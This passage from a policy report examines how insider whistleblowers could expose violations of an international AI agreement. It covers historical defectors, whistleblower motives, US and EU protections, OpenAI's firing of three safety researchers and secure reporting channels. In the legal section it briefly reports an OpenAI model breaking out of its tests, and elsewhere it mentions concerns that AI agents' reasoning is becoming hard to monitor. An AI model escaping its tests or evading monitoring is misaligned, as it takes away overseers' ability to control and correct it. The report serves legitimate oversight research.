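| Mirzayanov | At home, while still employed | Conceded some research after his arrest, denied it in 2018 |
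| Kamel | Abroad | Days |
| Snowden | Abroad | Days |

All of these insiders except Mirzayanov left their country before speaking out. The former head of Moscow's anti-doping laboratory also left first, and described Russia's state doping program from the United States. This fits the concern that a state could silence its staff by keeping them at home. But even the Soviet Union, which was very good at restricting travel, let the director of a secret weapons institute visit France. A government that wants to use or buy foreign technology may find it hard to keep every senior specialist at home. AI researchers who have already left their jobs and emigrated may be the easiest to reach, although their knowledge goes out of date.

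Leaving the country did not always make an insider safe. Israeli agents abducted Vanunu in Italy, and Kamel was killed after he returned to Iraq. Insiders were safer when a government offered protection from the first day, as Britain did for Pasechnik.

The effect of a report seems to have depended less on the quality of the evidence than on whether anyone had the power to act on it. Vanunu had photographs and convinced expert questioners, but no one could compel Israel to open the plant. Snowden's documents reached a country where courts and a legislature could stop the program. When Kamel defected, inspectors were already working in Iraq, and the Security Council would not lift sanctions without their approval. His case is the closest precedent for an insider reporting to an AI inspectorate, and it led to the fastest disclosure by a government hiding weapons. But it was unusual because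 Iraq had recently lost a war. Under an AI agreement between the United States and China, no one would have comparable power over either country.

The Soviet case suggests that inspections might be slow to start when the accused state is a great power. Fifteen months passed between Pasechnik's defection and the first visit, enough time to complete six 72-day training runs like the one in the earlier example. A fixed deadline for inspections, such as the 24 hours in the draft treaty, would remove most of that delay. Russia accepted the same notice period in 1992, but only for non-military sites.

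### Sixty thousand employees and a 14-year secret

Judging by headcount alone, one would expect the Soviet program to have come out much sooner. Suppose 60,000 people worked on it throughout the 14 years between the treaty's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection. Even at Grimes's lowest leak rate, about 4.1 per million people per year, the expected number of leaks over that time is about 3.4 (60,000 × 0.0000041 × 14), and the chance of no leak is about 3% (e^(−3.4)). If the workforce averaged only 30,000 because it was still growing, that chance would be about 18%. At Grimes's highest rate, 60,000 people would have produced more than one leak a month on average.

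But few of these people could have exposed the program. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had clearance to know that the work was offensive, according to the University of Maryland slides. The rest heard one of two cover stories, which insiders called "legends". The general public and junior staff were told that the institute did civilian research, and people who learned more, that it was working on defenses against biological attack. Zilinskas writes that most of the scientists, engineers and technicians did not know the ultimate purpose of their work.

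If the 0.7% share at Vector held for all 60,000 people, only about 430 knew officially about the violation. Applying Grimes's method to 430 people over 14 years gives about 115 leaks per million people per year, well within his range of roughly 4 to 245. So the Soviet record is compatible with his estimates, but only if the count is limited to people who understood the violation. The same share of GPT-4's 287 contributors would be two people.

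The figure of 430 may be too low. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who held a senior post in the program, thought that anyone but a child would have understood what the work was for. If he was right, thousands of people guessed and said nothing, and the rate of reporting per person was much lower. The security service gave them a reason to keep quiet by telling them the United States had a program too. Scientists at military institutes knew about the treaty and heard the same justification.

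Not knowing the rules may have mattered as much as not knowing about the work. When the convention took effect, the newspaper Pravda reported it but left out the convention's first two articles, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Some Biopreparat scientists later said that nobody had told them about the convention.

Cover stories work well in biology because researchers use the same organisms and much of the same equipment to make vaccines and weapons. An AI developer could hardly mislead the engineer who manages a training run about its size, but it could keep the agreement's limit from her, much as Pravda kept the ban from its readers. This is a reason to publish the rules widely.

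The insiders also held different kinds of positions. Pasechnik, Alibek and Kamel were senior managers whom their governments had good reason to vet, while Vanunu was a technician and Snowden a contractor. A state therefore can't protect a secret by watching only one level of an organization. Still, nobody as junior as Vanunu seems to have exposed the Soviet program, which was more strictly compartmentalized.

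### The programs missing from the list

Like Grimes's three scandals, these cases include only programs that insiders exposed. They show that insiders can expose state secrets, including those of police states, but not how often they do.

The civilian and military sides of the Soviet program allow a partial comparison, since almost everything known about the program comes from the civilian side. Zilinskas found in 2006 that nobody from the Ministry of Defense had spoken truthfully about the military side, which he considered the larger and more important part. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reported that this had not changed. The military officers and officials who ran the program had denied that it existed or that it was offensive, and the documents were still classified. Biopreparat scientists had learned a little from military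 colleagues during joint work or in relaxed conversation. Russian law makes it a crime to reveal details of secret programs from before 1992. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, even the fullest history leaves unknown what three military laboratories have been doing since 1992. Foreign governments may know more, since other defectors have spoken to intelligence agencies without being publicly named.

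Some large programs stayed out of public view until their own governments announced them. On August 6, 1945, the day an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima, President Harry Truman revealed the Manhattan Project. He said that 125,000 people had worked on it at the peak of construction and that few of them knew what they were producing. None of them had made the secret public, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs and several others had described the work to Soviet intelligence during the war. Counting only public revelations therefore understates how often insiders talk. But an inspectorate would learn nothing from a spy like Fuchs unless the government he reported to chose to share the information.

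South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Other governments had suspected a weapons program since at least 1977, when a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari. The public learned about the finished weapons in March 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk told parliament. If he had kept quiet and inspectors had found nothing in the country's records, South Africa might be one of the cases missing from the list.

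## What moves AI company employees to report and what stops them

The calculations so far use the same small chance of reporting a violation for every insider in a group. An insider's actual chance depends on how strongly she objects to what she has seen, how much reporting would harm her and whether she expects anyone to act on her report. There is little research on these motives because programs that pay whistleblowers try to keep them anonymous, and people who stay silent seldom publicly explain why.

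### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker built their dataset to fill part of this gap. They drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group, and one on Wikipedia. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on a typical case, reading interviews and press reports, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organization, the wrongdoing and the report. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries.

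The typical whistleblower in the sample was a man in his mid-forties doing well at a large organization. At least two-thirds first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, and at least 77% did so while they still worked there.

Beri and Baker recorded what seemed to encourage and deter each person, and marked a case as unclear when the evidence was weak:

| Factor | Effect | Present | Absent | Unclear |
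|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral concern | Encouraged | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| Grudge | Encouraged | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Money | Encouraged | 8 | 22 | 0 |
| Protection or anonymity | Encouraged | 8 | 19 | 3 |
| Gain in social standing | Encouraged | 1 | 19 | 10 |
| Loss of social standing | Deterred | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Fear of retaliation | Deterred | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Doubt that anyone would act | Deterred | 12 | 5 | 13 |
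| Legal consequences | Deterred | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Harm to the organization | Deterred | 2 | 25 | 3 |

Many of the results are ranges because some cases were unclear. For example, fear of retaliation was present in 13 cases and possibly in 12 more, which is between 43% and 83% of cases.

Moral concern played a part in at least 87% of the 30 cases and money in 27%. Rewards could probably motivate a larger share, because only four of the 30 people reported through a process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker recommend rewards for AI whistleblowers, possibly larger than those the Securities and Exchange Commission pays.

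The whistleblowers had good reason to fear retaliation. About 57–67% of them experienced it, most often as harassment or unjust dismissal, and at least 13% received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of 43–57% of the whistleblowers and helped the careers of 17–30%.

### What the sample leaves out

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small, that 73% of the cases are American, and that it includes only reports that succeeded and became famous. The selection of famous cases probably explains why only 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, since a named person makes a better news story. Even if the 30 were a random sample of all whistleblowers, 17 cases of retaliation would be compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 73%.

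The missing cases matter most for the figure on moral concern, which covers only people who reported. An inspectorate would want to know how those people differ from colleagues who knew the same things and kept quiet. If 87% of the silent colleagues objected just as strongly, moral concern would not help predict who reports. Beri and Baker looked for information about such colleagues but found too little to publish.

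Other research supports the finding that conscience matters even when money is available. Beri and Baker cite a 2010 study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues. The whistleblowers stood to receive 15–25% of whatever the government recovered, but gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. Half also described health problems caused by stress. Legal protection and rewards might reduce these problems but probably not remove them.

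AI staff may have more to lose than most of the sample. Beri and Baker point out that leading developers pay extremely well and the industry is small and close-knit, so a whistleblower could lose a lot of money as well as friends. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed in 2025 that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. An engineer who hopes for such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with every developer, including those she has never worked for.

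### Contracts that buy silence

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's lifelong non-disparagement agreement despite a large financial threat, which shows that such threats can fail. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an article by advocates of stronger protection, reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo could not have counted on that when he refused. It is also not known how many departing employees signed similar agreements because they could not afford the financial risk.

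In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

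An international agreement would remove part of the second obstacle. Once a state had written a compute cap into its own law, an engineer who reported her employer for exceeding it would have the protection given to people who report illegal acts. She would still have no such protection for reporting a concern about a dangerous model that broke no rule, unless the agreement covered those reports too, as Article X of the draft treaty does.

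Confidentiality agreements are also easier to address than most deterrents, because a legislature can make them unenforceable against protected reports. Dismissal is harder to address because the employer can give another reason for it. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. Almost nobody outside the company can tell which account is right.

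### Three dismissals at OpenAI

According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

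OpenAI has defended the dismissals without disclosing what the three did. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described. They also said that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising them. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link it to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

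The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, and he denies leaking its intellectual property. In their joint letter, the researchers wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

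Wang's case concerns an executive's email account. In a post on X that Forlini reported, she said OpenAI had given her access to the account for recruiting and its IT staff had not completed her request to remove that access. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the letter describes how she notified an executive after accidentally opening a sensitive message. All three fired researchers deny being the source of a September article in The Information about how hard OpenAI's Astra model is to monitor.

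Critics see the dismissals as a warning to others. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said it looked as though OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) points out that OpenAI's president had signed the White House Accord, which includes a commitment to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, two days before news of the dismissals broke. Koch and his co-authors help AI whistleblowers and want stronger laws, so they have a stake in the dispute.

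The public evidence does not settle the dispute, and each side may be partly right. An employee can break an information rule while doing honest safety work, and an employer can enforce a rule more strictly against someone it finds troublesome. The uncertainty itself makes staff less willing to report. Staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong cannot tell which conversations are safe, and the cautious ones will probably avoid them all. The researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Nobody seems to have measured this, and OpenAI maintains that it encourages open debate.

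None of the three claims to have reported a violation to a regulator. Korbak's dispute is over talks with an assessor his own employer had invited. A developer's staff would be in a similar position if embedded evaluators became part of verification. Employees whose job is to answer an evaluator's questions need written rules, agreed beforehand, about what they may disclose. The limits that Baker and colleagues propose to protect trade secrets could therefore protect staff as well. Someone independent would also have to judge alleged breaches, because otherwise the inspected party could decide after a damaging conversation that the employee had said too much.

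### US law in December 2026

No federal law specifically protects AI company employees who report dangers. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees, and the protections for private-sector workers generally apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing. Before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI model broke out of its tests. Sayidali and colleagues consider it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen that this might happen and warned a government body.

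California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some AI employees, but according to Sayidali and colleagues it covers safety disclosures only about catastrophic dangers, meaning those that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An engineer who knew that her employer had used two and a half times the computing allowed by a treaty might struggle to show that the run threatened harm on that scale. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed the group of people who qualify for protection. A narrow group is a serious defect for verification because cluster managers, technicians and suppliers may be the only people who notice an undeclared site.

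New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has opened a portal where AI workers can report unsafe conduct confidentially (Laguerre 2026, *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available*). Connecticut has adopted rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection, according to *United States*, a survey of the new requirements by the lawyer Tam.

The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Democratic Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but Legal 500's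 *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) lists independent contractors among those the original act would cover. Contractor coverage matters because many people who build and run data centers are not the developer's employees.

Grassley tried in late September to speed the act through the Senate by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in early November. Congress had also not completed the defense bill by December 1, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a bipartisan push to add chip export limits to the bill. If the protections do not pass before this Congress ends in early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. One competing draft, from Anthropic, would require large developers to protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety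 Bill* (2026).

Even if Congress passed the act unchanged, it would be poorly suited to an international agreement. It covers violations of federal AI law, so it would cover a treaty breach only if Congress had written the treaty's limits into that law. It also protects reports of security lapses that could let foreign entities acquire AI technology. An employee who described her employer's training methods to an international inspectorate might appear to be causing such a lapse.

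### When the violator is one's own government

All these laws assume that the government wants to hear the report. An employee who discovers that her own government has broken an agreement has to take information from the state and give it to a body that the state's rivals help run.

Government organizations account for 43% of Beri and Baker's cases, and three cases concern the NSA. People expose their own governments, then, but Beri and Baker do not report those whistleblowers' motives separately. Three of the four whistleblowers who sought anonymity had leaked information about the US government: Thomas Tamm, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner. Manning and Winner did not remain anonymous.

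Under secrecy laws, employees who report could go to prison as well as lose their jobs. US prosecutors would be more likely to use the Espionage Act, as they did against Edward Snowden, than to charge treason, which the Constitution limits to waging war on the country or aiding its enemies. The Espionage Act has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. A treaty could require each party to exempt reports to the inspectorate, but an insider would have to report before anyone had confirmed the violation, then rely on a court to agree, perhaps years later, that she had acted in good faith.

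More AI employees may soon work under security rules of this kind. A Senate bill introduced in September would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report how they vet staff and guard against insider threats, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The bill may never become law. Theft of AI models is a real danger, but software that detects employees copying files to sell would also detect an employee copying them for an inspectorate, and her managers would have no reason to assume that she had the better motive.

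Patriotism can either encourage or deter reporting. Concern about harm to the organization was the rarest deterrent that Beri and Baker recorded, present in two of 30 cases. But loyalty to a country is probably much stronger than loyalty to an employer, and an insider may believe that exposing the project would give an advantage to a rival that is also cheating.

An employee's belief about whether a rival country is complying could decide whether she reports a violation. Suppose an engineer learns that her government has secretly broken a training cap. She values stopping the violation at 100 if the rival is complying. If the rival is also cheating, stopping would leave only her country restrained, which she counts as a loss of 60. If she thinks the rival is cheating with probability x, a successful report is worth 100(1 − x) − 60x, or 100 − 160x, to her. That is 68 when x is 20%, 20 when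 x is 50%, and negative when x exceeds 62.5%. These values are invented, but they show how a government could silence a conscientious employee without threatening her, by convincing her that the rival is cheating. The Soviet security service did something similar when it told weapons scientists that the United States had a program too.

The same reasoning suggests that devices and inspections could make insiders more willing to speak. If power meters and site visits give an engineer good evidence that the rival is complying, x falls and she can more easily justify a report to herself. A reporting channel that works in only one country has the opposite effect, because she knows that her counterparts abroad cannot expose their own government.

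The engineer also has to trust the body that receives her report. Doubt that a report would lead to action deterred at least 40% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study, who mostly dealt with domestic organizations. An international inspectorate would have to persuade her that its staff would not give her name to her government, that her information would not reach a rival's military, and that politics would not stop an inspection. If she thinks the inspectorate has only a one-in-four chance of acting, a report worth 68 falls in value to 17, and one worth 20 falls to 5. A personal loss of 10 would then deter her from making the second report but not the first.

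Many people would first report inside their organization. Half of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied did so, though at least 83% had gone outside by their last report. An internal complaint at a company takes time and may lose the employee their job, but in a covert state project it would alert the security service to the employee. If half of the people willing to report complained to a superior first, and the state silenced all of them, each person's chance of a successful report would fall from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of at least one successful report would then fall from 94% to 76% for a group of 287 people, and from 21% to 11% for a project of 24. Training staff to contact the inspectorate first might prevent some of this loss, but the state planning the violation would be responsible for that training.

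## How a report could reach an international inspectorate safely

An engineer who reports a covert project needs to keep three things from her government: what she says, who she is, and that a report exists. The third matters because a security service that knows only that a message has gone from a laboratory to the inspectorate can question everyone who works there, move the chips and delete the logs before inspectors arrive.

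### What encryption can hide

Most online reporting forms use TLS, the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser. It scrambles the report on its way to the recipient, but anyone watching the network can usually see which website the sender visited. A VPN sends her traffic through another company's server, so someone watching her local network can see only that she is using a VPN. Tor passes the traffic through three relays that volunteers run. Each relay has the addresses of only its immediate neighbors in the chain, so no single relay can link her to the inspectorate.

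The table compares these routes with regular visits to the inspectorate. It assumes that nobody has tampered with the sender's computer and that no camera is pointed at her.

| Route | Content of the report | Sender's identity | Fact that she made contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web form with TLS | Hidden | Network operator can trace her | Visible |
| Web form through a VPN | Hidden | Hidden unless the VPN company cooperates with her government | Hidden, but her use of a VPN is visible |
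| Web form through Tor | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden, but her use of Tor is often visible |
| Visit that all relevant staff make | Hidden if the building is secure | Hidden from her government, known to inspectors | Hidden, because everyone goes |

Those assumptions are often false for the people who matter most, because a keystroke recorder or a camera above the desk can capture the report before the computer encrypts it. Sensible anti-doping guidance on the website of the international ju-jitsu federation (JJIF) advises informants to use a personal computer, avoid machines connected to an organization's internal network, and check that no name appears in the properties of an uploaded file. This helps against an employer who monitors the office, but much less against a state that can also get into the engineer's home.

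Some insiders would still be safe enough reporting online. A warehouse worker who once unloaded a strange delivery may not be under surveillance at all, and Baker and colleagues accept that Tor may be adequate for people the state does not watch closely.

### Visits that everyone makes

For closely watched staff, Baker and colleagues propose meetings in person, which the inspected party would have to allow:

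1. The inspectorate sets up a building that it physically secures, perhaps a small office near the employer's own.
2. The agreement obliges the inspected party to send its relevant employees there at regular intervals. Since they all go, a visit does not mark anyone out as an informant.
3. Inspectors check that the right people have come. They can look at publications and social media, ask questions that a person in that job should be able to answer, and consider whether the number of people in each role is normal.
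4. Each employee talks with the inspectors. She may also read the entries about her own work on the supervised computer described earlier.
5. Every visit lasts equally long, whether or not the employee has anything to report.

If inspectors visited every three months, an engineer who discovered a violation on day 25 of a 72-day training run would have only about an even chance of seeing one before the run ended (47 remaining days out of 91). Monthly visits would guarantee her a meeting in time.

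Checking who attends is probably the weakest step, because the inspected state draws up the list. It could leave out an engineer it distrusts and send a trusted colleague in her place. Baker and colleagues reply that members of an incomplete or false group could expose the deception themselves, but the state would have picked them for their loyalty. It would be better for the inspectorate to compile its own list. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI, which is few enough for an inspectorate to follow their careers through published papers. It could then ask to meet a specialist who had suddenly stopped publishing. This would miss people who had never published, such as a security service's own programmers.

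The supervised computer is also vulnerable, because the inspected party loads the files and guards the machine. The computer could secretly record which entries an employee opened and how long she spent on each. To reduce this risk, the inspectorate could borrow a practice from nuclear inspections, where facility owners may examine a random sample of the inspectors' measuring devices for unauthorized functions. The inspectorate could bring several identical computers, let the inspected party take some of them apart, and use one of the others. Afterwards, both sides could watch someone destroy that computer's storage.

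A personal computer usually cannot handle model weights, which need a cluster. An engineer using one could check records of when each run started and how much computing it used, but not whether the weights were the ones she had trained. If she saw a false entry, she would have to hide her surprise until she was alone with an inspector.

After the visit, her security service can question her. Scher notes that the CIA and the NSA require polygraph tests for all personnel, although scientists have not established that these tests are reliable for screening. An unreliable test could still deter her if she believed it might work. The agreement could forbid questions about visits, but the rule would be hard to enforce, and it would conflict with the plan to let employees report to their own side when inspectors press them for trade secrets.

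An informant who meets inspectors in person also loses the anonymity that Tor provides, because they see her face. The inspectors could restore some of it by leaving each visitor alone for five minutes with a terminal that stores messages without recording their order. Most visitors would write nothing. If one visitor reported a hidden site, the inspectorate would know only that the report came from someone who visited that week.

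### What the visits would cost

Baker and colleagues describe personnel methods as relatively cheap, and a simple calculation for a single developer supports this. If an inspector can hold six one-hour meetings a day, 200 days a year, that makes 1,200 meetings. Meeting each of GPT-4's 287 listed contributors every three months would take 1,148 meetings a year, so one inspector could do it.

Meeting every employee would be harder at suppliers. Baker and colleagues note that TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, have around 100,000 employees each. Meeting everyone at one of these companies once a year would take about 83 full-time inspectors and about an hour of each employee's time, or roughly 0.05% of their working year, plus travel. This would cost little compared with a large data center, but a firm whose staff mostly have nothing to do with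 AI chips would have good reason to object. Each office and factory would also need a secured building nearby.

Baker and colleagues therefore suggest limiting visits mainly to the most relevant employees. For some specialties this is easy. One academic they interviewed put the number of hardware security researchers in the United States at 100 to 200, including graduate students, and another estimated at least 200 in Europe, so inspectors could invite nearly all of them. At a large supplier, it is harder to know in advance who is relevant, because a driver who delivers chips to a hidden site may look much like any other driver.

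Random selection would cover some of this gap. If 20 employees of a supplier knew about a secret delivery and inspectors invited 5% of the staff each year, there would be a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) that at least one of the 20 was invited in a given year. With three such employees, the chance falls to 14%. An invitation helps only if the recipient is willing to talk.

An employee who wants to report need not wait to be picked at random, however. If she could get out one short message asking for an invitation, perhaps from a borrowed phone, the inspectorate could add her name to an otherwise random list. She would then give the dangerous details in the secured building. This would work only if the inspectorate chose the names and the inspected party could not check how it had chosen them.

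### The EU's channel for AI

The closest existing channel for AI staff is the EU AI Office's online tool. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to the providers that the office supervises can send reports and documents in any EU language. A secure inbox lets them answer follow-up questions without giving a name. Other members of the public have to use a separate form, the *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires them to identify themselves.

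According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three designated staff members receive all reports and need the sender's consent to share her identity with anyone else. They confirm receipt within seven days and report back on the investigation within three months, or six at most. AIWI gave some advice on the channel's policies, so it is not a neutral judge, and it acknowledges that it cannot verify the protections in practice. Three months may be reasonable for a complaint about a product already on the market, but a 72-day training run could finish before the sender hears back.

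Until EU protection against retaliation began to cover reports made through the Commission's AI Act whistleblower tool in August 2026, confidentiality was the main safeguard, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It still is for people outside the EU. An engineer in California may use the tool, but EU law will not protect her job. An international inspectorate could likewise offer confidentiality, but not legal protection, to anyone whose government had turned against the agreement.

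The Commission does not say on the tool's page how many people have used it, so there is little evidence of whether confidentiality alone is enough. AI staff seem to want an official channel. One employee of a leading AI company told AIWI that it would be valuable to feel certain that sharing information this way was "both authorized and appropriate," an assurance that the dismissed OpenAI researchers lacked.

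### The anti-doping channels

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) faces a problem closer to that of an AI inspectorate, because it oversees national bodies that may help athletes cheat. Grigory Rodchenkov, the former head of Moscow's anti-doping laboratory, revealed in 2016 that the Russian state had done so. Infobae's *WADA launches the Speak Up! digital platform* (2021) reports that WADA's director general, Olivier Niggli, credits whistleblowers with triggering both of the agency's independent investigations, led by Richard Pound and Richard McLaren.

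WADA opened its reporting website, Speak Up, in March 2017 (FAI, *Speak Up!*), after both investigations had published their findings. The most important insiders in the field had therefore come forward without it. They did have an agency that could commission an investigation and a sports system that could exclude Russian teams. The website may make it easier for the next such insider to speak, but the Russian case is not evidence that it does.

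Informants can open a mailbox in WADA's reporting system with a case number and password instead of leaving contact details, according to JJIF. Reports go to confidential information managers in WADA's independent investigations department, as the Namibia National Olympic Committee's *Speak Up* explains. People can also report national anti-doping organizations that break the rules, according to the World DanceSport Federation's *Report Doping*, so a laboratory employee does not have to complain to the body she is accusing.

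UK Anti-Doping opened its own reporting channel in November 2020. The agency's *Standing up to doping* lists 75 reports in 2021, 110 in 2022, 184 in 2023, 211 in 2024 and 185 in 2025. Of the 2025 reports, 92 came through the online form, 55 by WhatsApp or text message, 27 by email and 11 by telephone.

The agency added WhatsApp and text messages in 2024, according to Insider Sport's *Could WhatsApp be the new front line in the fight against doping?* (2026). Staff can ask questions immediately, and the agency says it cannot see the sender's name or number. By 2025 these messages made up 30% of reports, but the total number of reports was almost the same as in 2023, so many people who used them might otherwise have filled in the form. The system hides the sender's identity only from the agency, and anyone who picks up the sender's phone can read the conversation unless the sender has deleted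 it.

A few hundred reports can still make a difference. UK Anti-Doping's *Louder whistle UKAD's intelligence reports boosted* states that more than 40% of the 27 sanctions the agency published in 2023 followed reports from the sporting community or the public, which means at least 11. Doping is more common than building a secret data center, and British informants do not risk prison, so an AI inspectorate should expect far fewer reports.

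### Why arms control offers no ready model

The main arms control bodies depend mostly on governments for outside information. Krawec examined 24 verification tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which draws on what a state reports about itself, what inspectors find, and other information, including open sources and what states volunteer about one another. She describes no channel for tips from individuals. A database automatically collects news reports, blog posts and social media entries for analysts to review, so a nuclear technician who published her story might well come to the agency's attention, but her government could read it too.

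The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can carry out a challenge inspection only if a member state requests one, so a chemist who knew of a hidden plant would in practice have to convince a foreign government to make the request. Article X of the draft treaty would remove that obstacle by letting the inspectorate's own analysts bring a case to its council.

### Who may open the file

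An inspectorate that receives reports directly has to protect them from its own staff. Scher mentions a technical body staffed by representatives of some signatory countries as one possible design. In such a body, a report about a covert American project might reach an American representative, who could warn Washington, or a Chinese one, who could send Beijing far more information than it needed to judge compliance.

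As in a covert project, a leak becomes more likely as more people know the secret, but here a leak endangers the insider. If each reader had a 2% chance of leaking her report, it would leak about 6% of the time with three readers and about 33% of the time with 20. The EU's three-person team is a sensible model in this respect. An inspectorate could also choose readers from countries without large AI projects, or let the insider choose which nationalities may read her report. It could keep her name separate from the content, so that the analysts judging a claim would not know who made it.

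These measures are harder to maintain once the inspectorate acts on a report. The draft treaty prohibits unauthorized disclosure of an insider's identity, but a council voting on a challenge inspection needs to see some of the evidence, and the accused state may sit on that council. Even without a leak, an inspection can help identify the insider. If 287 employees visit the inspectorate every month but only five know about a certain warehouse, the security service has only five suspects when inspectors arrive there. Compartmentalization reduces the number of people who could report a site and makes each of them easier to identify.

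The inspectorate could hide an inspection prompted by a report among other inspections. If it visited five randomly chosen buildings in the same month as the warehouse, the warehouse visit would look less like the result of a report. Under the draft treaty's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year on each party's territory, it could do this only three times a year. Delaying the inspection would also protect the insider but give the covert project more time. The inspectorate would have to decide how much risk she should bear, preferably after asking her through a mailbox like the ones in Europe and in sport.

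### Getting the insider and her family out

Some insiders will need to leave the country. The asylum and travel documents promised in Article X are most useful to people already abroad, because someone still at home has to cross a border controlled by her own government, which has the strongest reason to stop her. Leaving also reveals her identity, so an insider cannot use asylum and remain anonymous.

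Inspectors could arrange the employee's travel themselves. Scher and Thiergart recommend holding interviews in neutral places with guarantees of safety. An employee invited to a third country for an interview could then stay there. The UN Security Council tried to create this option for Iraqis in November 2002, when Resolution 1441 let inspectors interview them outside the country, without Iraqi officials present, and help their families travel with them. The inspectors had taken nobody abroad for interviews by the time they withdrew in March 2003, just before the invasion.

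Inviting a researcher and her children abroad for an interview puts her in danger, because her government will wonder why inspectors want to see her. Her departure would attract less suspicion if an agreement required a few dozen randomly selected researchers to attend interviews in a neutral country every year, with their families. A state would probably resist including families, since relatives at home help keep its researchers from defecting. Even if it agreed, most parents and siblings would stay behind.

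The choice of host country also matters. If a Chinese engineer received asylum in the United States, American intelligence would want to question her about much more than the violation, as British intelligence questioned Pasechnik for years. Beijing could then present her report as an ordinary defection, and other states might find it harder to trust. A country outside the US-Chinese rivalry would be a better host. It would have to let inspectors return to her with further questions, keep both sides' intelligence services away from her, and pay to protect her family long after the investigation ended.

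## Telling true reports from mistaken and planted ones

A report that reaches the inspectorate safely may still be false. An electrician may mistake a cryptocurrency mine for an AI data center, or someone may plant a false report to hurt a rival or for personal gain. Inspectors usually cannot tell at first whether a report is true.

### What one report is worth

Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 companies and 5% of them cheat. Insiders report a cheating company 60% of the time. An honest company is also reported 10% of the time, because some people make mistakes and others plant false reports to hurt the company. Then 30 of the 50 cheating companies and 95 of the 950 honest ones are reported, so only 24% of the 125 reported companies are cheating.

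Now suppose each company has a second person with the same 60% and 10% chances of reporting, who decides independently of the first. Both people would report an average of 18 of the 50 cheating companies (50 × 0.6 × 0.6) and 9.5 of the 950 honest ones (950 × 0.1 × 0.1). If inspectors receive two reports, there is therefore about a 65% chance that the company is cheating, and a third independent report would raise it to about 92%.

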